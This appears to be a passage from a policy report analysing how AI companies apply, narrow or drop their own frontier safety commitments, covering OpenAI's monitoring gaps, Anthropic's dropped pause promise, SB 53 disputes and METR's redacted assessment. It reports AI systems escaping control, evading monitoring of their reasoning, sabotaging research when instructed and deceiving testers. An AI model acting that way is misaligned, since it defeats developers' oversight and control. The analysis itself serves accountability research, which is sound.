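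OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a wider scope. It covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do, and updates and distilled models that prove unexpectedly capable. In doubtful cases, a group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered.

Anthropic's policy requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover an unreleased model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already reported. This leaves much to the company's judgment, but the report must at least cover any internal model that does large-scale research without human direction. An outsider with access could check whether a model does this.

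The Hugging Face break-in shows the risk of excluding some internal uses of a model from monitoring. OpenAI had been monitoring what it considered its riskiest internal work, but not every training run and test in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. That is a legitimate reason to monitor selectively, but OpenAI had chosen what to monitor based on too low an estimate of the model's abilities.

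### Thieves a safeguard need not stop

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a security standard called ASL-3 once a model became dangerous enough, to prevent theft of its weights. On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote and widened the group of thieves the standard did not have to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic (2026).

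Anthropic's amended ASL-3 standard no longer requires protection against an engineer who knows the company's systems well and copies a model's weights to sell to a criminal gang. The old standard covered this theft because the engineer wasn't working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It could fairly argue that hardly any organisation can reliably stop a trusted expert from stealing, and that it is better to admit this than to claim a protection it doesn't have. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 also included measures that would hinder such theft, such as requiring several people to authorise access to the weights.

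But the danger from insiders had not fallen in May 2025, and Anthropic changed the criterion just before applying it. Outsiders therefore never learned whether the company could have met the old criterion, though the timing doesn't prove that it would have failed.

Anthropic has since brought insiders back into its policy through a recommendation for the whole industry. It says that once AI can automate AI research, even malicious staff with full access, including the chief executive, should get little help toward causing a catastrophe. The company plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour, but it does not promise to meet the recommendation if other companies do not.

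### The promise to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

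Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to a statement reported by Firstpost.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds the Risk Reports, and a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The company says it would still "strongly consider" a pause if safety required one.

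Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Still, he preferred that Anthropic do this openly rather than break the promise silently later or resort to "silently changing the RSP right before a release". A commenter under the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was more critical, arguing that if the promise had always depended on other companies making the same one, the policy could have said so. The commenter called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

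The commenter is right about the size of the change. A promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause, because pausing then puts a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic removed this case from its promise. The company's concern about competitors is reasonable, but it gave up the promise before anything had tested it. Anthropic itself says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

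### When a competitor releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a rival-release clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards against that danger if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
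- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the competitor and shares information to support that claim.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to this judgment, so OpenAI could accept a weaker safeguard partly because of a competitor without announcing it.

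Anthropic has no exact equivalent, but it may defend a decision by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must compare itself with its competitors in the Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay a model that can automate AI research until it has a strong argument that the danger is contained. This promise applies only while Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors.

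Northgate's situation illustrates the case for such clauses. Suppose a competitor releases an unfiltered model that gives beginners as much help with biological weapons as Northgate's would without its filter. An attacker whom Northgate's filter blocks can use the competitor's model instead. The filter now prevents few attacks, but it still annoys honest biologists, who may take their business to the less careful company.

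This argument is strongest if the competitor's model is downloadable, because nobody can recall the copies. If the competitor runs the model on its own computers, it can add a filter next month. If Northgate has removed its own filter by then, its model would be the easiest one to misuse. Some attackers will also try only the product they already know. OpenAI's first condition, no meaningful increase in overall risk, should therefore be hard to meet when the competitor can still fix its model.

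OpenAI's third condition prevents a spiral in which each company keeps undercutting the last, but it still lets the most careless company set the minimum for the others. Suppose Northgate and two competitors each have protection worth 8 out of 10, and a fourth company releases a dangerous model with protection worth 3. If all three careful companies had OpenAI's clause, they could drop from 8 to just above 3 but no further, because each must stay above the fourth company.

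Conditional promises have the opposite problem, because each company may wait for another to act first. Anthropic commits to following its industry recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If every company adopted this rule, all of them could want strict safeguards and still none would start. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments that depend on competitors apply. A company can help break the deadlock by publishing evidence of its own safeguards, which Anthropic says it intends to do.

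OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some evidence that a leading company can pause alone, at least briefly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, without waiting for its competitors. A serious unsolved danger might require a much longer pause.

Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. OpenAI's Pachocki wants frameworks like these to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Until that happens, a rival-release clause is defensible for downloadable models if outsiders can check the claim about the competitor. Without that check, a company under commercial pressure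 decides for itself that its competitor has made a safeguard pointless.

### "Where appropriate"

A framework can also keep a duty but let the company decide when it applies. In the Governance Framework, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice, and "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments. It will consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but needn't update it if it plans to release a better model in less than a month. If that release were delayed, the old report could stay in use for longer than a month.

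Vague wording affects the danger thresholds too. A model reaches the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold for hacking only if it can automate attacks or the search for exploitable flaws. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The post also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that a safeguard works.

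Some of this discretion is necessary, because nobody can list in advance every test a new model will need. A company can also use it cautiously. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A stricter rule that required proof of danger would have led to weaker safeguards in those cases.

### Scoring the frameworks

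*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures how much companies commit to in their frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI examined the frameworks of twelve companies that had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores.

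Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, all close to the median of 18%. A company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best promise that any company already makes on each criterion. For instance, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was 0%.

The scores are a limited guide to safety. A company gains points for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for an earlier version of its framework, which still contained the promise to pause. Another ranking, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, so the order of the companies depends heavily on what is measured.

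### Changes to the text

The same researchers found that some companies had weakened promises without clearly justifying the change. They argue that without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is learning from experience or lowering its standards. xAI's draft framework had specific danger thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI may have had a technical reason to drop the thresholds, but a reader comparing the two versions would naturally suspect that it had lowered its standards.

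Anthropic keeps a public version history, which makes its changes easier to judge. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. The history also records strengthened promises. For example, an April 2026 change gave the Trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. OpenAI promises in its Governance Framework to publish material changes and their justifications within 30 days, as SB 53 requires.

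The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be current. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI's own announcement said only that it "will evolve" the document. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release but does not appear to replace the framework.

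The delay matters because the 2025 text is least specific about the most dangerous models. It says OpenAI will halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't define that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and still linked to the 2025 framework.

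## What happens when a company decides its own safeguard does not apply?

Since 2025, critics have repeatedly accused AI companies of releasing models without safeguards or reports that the companies' own rules required. The companies usually reply that the rule didn't cover that model, and so far no regulator or court has publicly decided who was right. In the best-documented dispute, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the rule's wording favours the critics, though OpenAI's reading isn't absurd. Companies have also sometimes applied a threshold to their own disadvantage.

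### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

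For a model rated High in hacking, the framework requires safeguards against misuse by customers and, "for large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's wishes). OpenAI described its misuse safeguards at length but did not claim to have met the misalignment standard. The reason it gave, in a note late in the card, was that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

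*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

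Four passages of OpenAI's framework bear on the dispute:

| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High hacking ability | Misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Risks of High hacking ability | A model might bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A High rating in any tracked danger calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report | Midas Project, though the column heading is "Potential response" |
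| Appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy is one way to show that the risk is small enough | Mostly Midas Project |

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The framework names only one danger from a misaligned model that can hack, and ties that danger to long-range autonomy. A safeguard against a danger that can't arise would be wasted effort, so it is reasonable to think the drafters meant to require the safeguard only for models with long-range autonomy. But they wrote other conditions into the list of safeguards, such as "for external deployment", and did not include long-range autonomy.

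The appendix is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with misalignment. One is that the model can't act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI would therefore meet the requirement by showing in a report that the model lacks autonomy. But OpenAI reads the requirement as not applying to such a model at all, which means it doesn't have to write the report.

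This matters more because OpenAI had no good test. It wrote in the card that it lacked "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Some other results suggested that the model might have this autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, which OpenAI saw as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks, so OpenAI's judgment may have been correct.

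The bigger weakness is that OpenAI used two standards of proof in the same card. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't properly test for it. Apollo Research, an outside laboratory that tested the model for OpenAI, found it better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on inability. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind. The company monitored staff use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

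The Midas Project therefore has the better reading, though it can be disputed. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the clause the same way in April 2025, long before the dispute began, but qualified its reading with "probably". OpenAI could have avoided the legal question by amending the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Critics would still have complained that the promise was weaker, but they could not have said that OpenAI had broken it.

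The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding followed. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in a later version of the framework, but has apparently not published one yet. The clause also matters for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card describes the first general-purpose model for which the company put High-level hacking safeguards in place. The Hugging Face break-in in July involved stronger models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, but it shows that using such models internally became a real danger within five months.

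### The missing risk tiers

According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits the company to assess each new model for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Each tier has its own safeguards, and SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the framework.

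OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave any tiers. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

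That answer explains how the two documents relate, but not why the tiers were missing. OpenAI could argue that it had given the same information under other names. The cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, and a tier number adds little for a reader who already knows that Astra is Critical for hacking. OpenAI could also argue that it had assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 requires published summaries of these assessments, so OpenAI might still have breached the law by keeping the tiers private.

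Neither argument works well for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, under adversarial conditions, Astra-class models could evade the company's monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly when testers told them to. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. These findings are useful and partly unflattering, but they don't show which tier OpenAI thought Astra belonged in, or which safeguards it therefore had to apply. The allegation about loss of control looks stronger than the one about hacking.

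### What the Attorney General has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta has subpoenaed OpenAI, though apparently not over the tiers or GPT-5.3-Codex. He opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served the subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

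California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict control of its tests while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In August, OpenAI had given a milder explanation for the gap: it had concentrated its monitoring on the riskiest work.

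The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws may suit the state better, because the state had already said that SB 53 did not require a report on the break-in. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case. But a court could decide the lawsuit without ruling on what "in conjunction with" means or whether OpenAI was required to provide a tier.

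### "Not a frontier model", "experimental" and "for coding"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. Critics replied that OpenAI had promised governments to be open about its models. OpenAI later said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, a more capable model that it released two days after GPT-4.1 with a full card. That is a reasonable argument, since the stronger model got the closer examination, but OpenAI alone decided what "frontier" meant. SB 53 has since replaced that judgment with a compute threshold, which has its own problems, but a company can't redefine it on the day of a release.

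Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. The company said it had tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available, although anyone could already use it. The first card appeared about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The "experimental" label might still help a company today, because SB 53 doesn't count a model as deployed if outsiders receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company would struggle to use that exception for a model it had opened to the general public, but the exception might cover a "preview" for a few hundred business customers.

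*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, describes two more disputes in which the Midas Project was the accuser. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. This is the weakest excuse of the group, because a coding model often works for long stretches without a person reading each step, so its user has more need of honest reports about what it has done. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

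Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on each answer. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests before launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

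That inference is plausible but unproven, and some of the gap in scores probably came from the extra thinking time. The complaint doesn't depend on it, because Google's rule requires new tests whenever the product's performance improves enough, whichever model it uses. Google may well have met this standard with its further tests, but outsiders had only Google's statement to rely on.

### Thresholds applied at a cost

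Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, says in a statement quoted by Gallagher that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account makes it more impressive when a company declares that its system has met a capability threshold.

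On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might be Critical for hacking, the highest level in its framework, and it confirmed the rating before releasing the model in September. OpenAI required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept a significant amount of work paused until it could move that work to more secure systems. A company that only wanted to sell the model quickly would have had a strong incentive to choose the lower rating, High. The Critical rating had some commercial value, since customers could take it as a sign that Astra was extremely capable, but hardly enough to make up for the delays.

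OpenAI was strict about whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, but it still decided for itself what the rating required. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was much less clear about whether it had complied. Apart from the two-week pause in August, it let some Astra training and testing go ahead under stricter controls. Those controls might meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI didn't say so in its August announcement. It wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework.

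Anthropic made a similar declaration in November. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects the speed-up. On 5 November, METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations and overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

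Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence from current models, so this was a cautious use of the rule. It is harder to say how much credit it deserves for acting voluntarily, because the declaration came five days after METR's criticism and American law penalises companies that mislead investors in an S-1. Anthropic may have reached its conclusion independently of both. But if they did contribute, that is encouraging, because other companies' thresholds could come under the same pressures. A vague threshold is harder for an evaluator to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

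### The exclusions nobody disputes

These cases can't show how often companies wrongly exclude a model from a safeguard, because a dispute arises only when there is a published rule, a published sign that the company didn't follow it, and somebody with the time to compare them. Without the note in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, critics would have had much less to argue about. If Northgate's managers agree at a meeting that a model isn't "new", and the company's report never mentions the question, a watchdog has nothing to find.

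Counting disputes would therefore be unfair to companies that publish a lot. OpenAI appears in most of the cases here and also publishes long system cards and detailed frameworks. Most of the recent allegations come from one organisation, the Midas Project, and depend on which documents its staff chose to read.

The lawsuit gives some idea of how much outsiders can miss. By September 2026 the public knew of a handful of times OpenAI's agents had escaped control. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI has since admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these incidents may have been trivial, and an incident isn't an exclusion. But the public learned of that number only after the state opened an investigation.

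One way around the problem is to check every company against the same list of promises, whether or not anyone has complained. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for the 16 companies that made eight safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator with enough evidence.

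Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may have broken it, or may have kept it and had good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. A zero can also reflect an honest exclusion, because some commitments suited some companies badly. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

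The scope of the commitments also let companies avoid them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company that never built a stronger model had promised nothing about its models. GPT-4.1 probably was stronger, so under this text OpenAI arguably had to publish a report on it, regardless of what the company later meant by "frontier". For companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Such a company could then release any number of models slightly weaker than its best one without the commitments applying to them.

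## What may a company withhold, and can outsiders tell what is missing?

A company that controls what it publishes can hide any other exclusion. The rules let AI companies withhold information to protect security, trade secrets or the public, and outsiders often can't tell which of these was the real reason. In November 2026 METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about the company. Readers learned METR's conclusions and roughly what was missing, but they couldn't check the conclusions.

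In the dishonest version of Northgate's story, the invented company used a misleading comparison to justify leaving off its biological filter. Any biologist can object to that comparison if the release report describes it, but if Northgate blacks it out as sensitive, the report looks the same as it would in the honest version.

Some secrecy is still justified. A full account of the trial might show an attacker which laboratory steps the model helps with most, and details of the filter would help people get around it. Competitors could also copy training methods that Northgate spent years developing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

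### What the rules allow

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Northgate might write, "We removed the trial protocol because it names steps useful to an attacker," or only, "We removed commercially sensitive material," which gives a reader much less information. The law sets no minimum level of detail. It also doesn't require Northgate to send the full text to anyone, so the five-year rule helps only if an investigator asks for it.

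The redaction rule also has a large gap, because SB 53 requires only summaries of a developer's risk assessments. Northgate can leave the awkward comparison out of its summary without having to justify the omission, since it hasn't redacted anything. The ban on misleading statements still applies, but someone has to discover the omission before the ban can be enforced.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes that officials must keep the report confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company may remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have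 to list what it removed. No summary is required for models that qualify as "similarly safe".

Leading AI companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate". A company using this exception has to weigh its commercial secrets against the benefit to the public, which SB 53 and the Code don't require, but it makes that judgment itself.

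### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

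Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic kept the highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". SB 53's redaction rule didn't apply, because METR published the assessment and Anthropic didn't. Readers got even this short explanation because of the agreement between the two.

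METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can still learn a lot from what is left unredacted. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for this is mostly a benchmark index that rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR published these less convenient figures too, which is some reason to trust it on the rest. It also stated that its table and notes cover every redaction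 that mattered to its conclusions. A reader who believes this knows that no important gap went unmentioned, whereas the New York employers who publish nothing about their hiring software give outsiders no such assurance.

But the reader can't tell whether the missing evidence supports a figure above or below two, or how heavily METR relied on it. It is even harder to judge what happens next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis. Readers who doubt that finding therefore have very little evidence they can use to challenge it.

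METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. This reliance matters more because METR had no established rules to apply, whereas a financial auditor can give a one-page opinion because readers know the accounting rules behind it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, about which Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued more generally in September that nobody can build safety standards on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

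METR also disclosed other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That may be the most important of these limits, because no other outsider is in a position to say that a particular redaction was unreasonable.

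### Omissions that nobody marks

Anthropic's reports show how much a company can leave out without a visible redaction. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

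The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

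In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, partly based on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey summary counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was weak evidence in any case. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only what Anthropic presented. In an updated version of its review, METR noted that the report had no specific redactions to comment on but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

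Outsiders who get access can publish their findings without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR was assessing whether AI agents might act against the companies using them, which it could probably discuss without revealing as much about how to train a better model.

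### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four announced detailed terms, which the table compares with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
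|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information (on request) |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
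| Another limit | Anthropic dropped one planned check | Restrictions on using what staff say | No published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the staff who take part. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities, but only for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

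The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that a released model deceives testers in 2% of trials and an unreleased one does so in 30%. Transluce could publish only the first figure, even though OpenAI may already be using the second model to do its research. The ban is public, so readers will know that something is missing, but a report with only the 2% figure would still reassure them too much.

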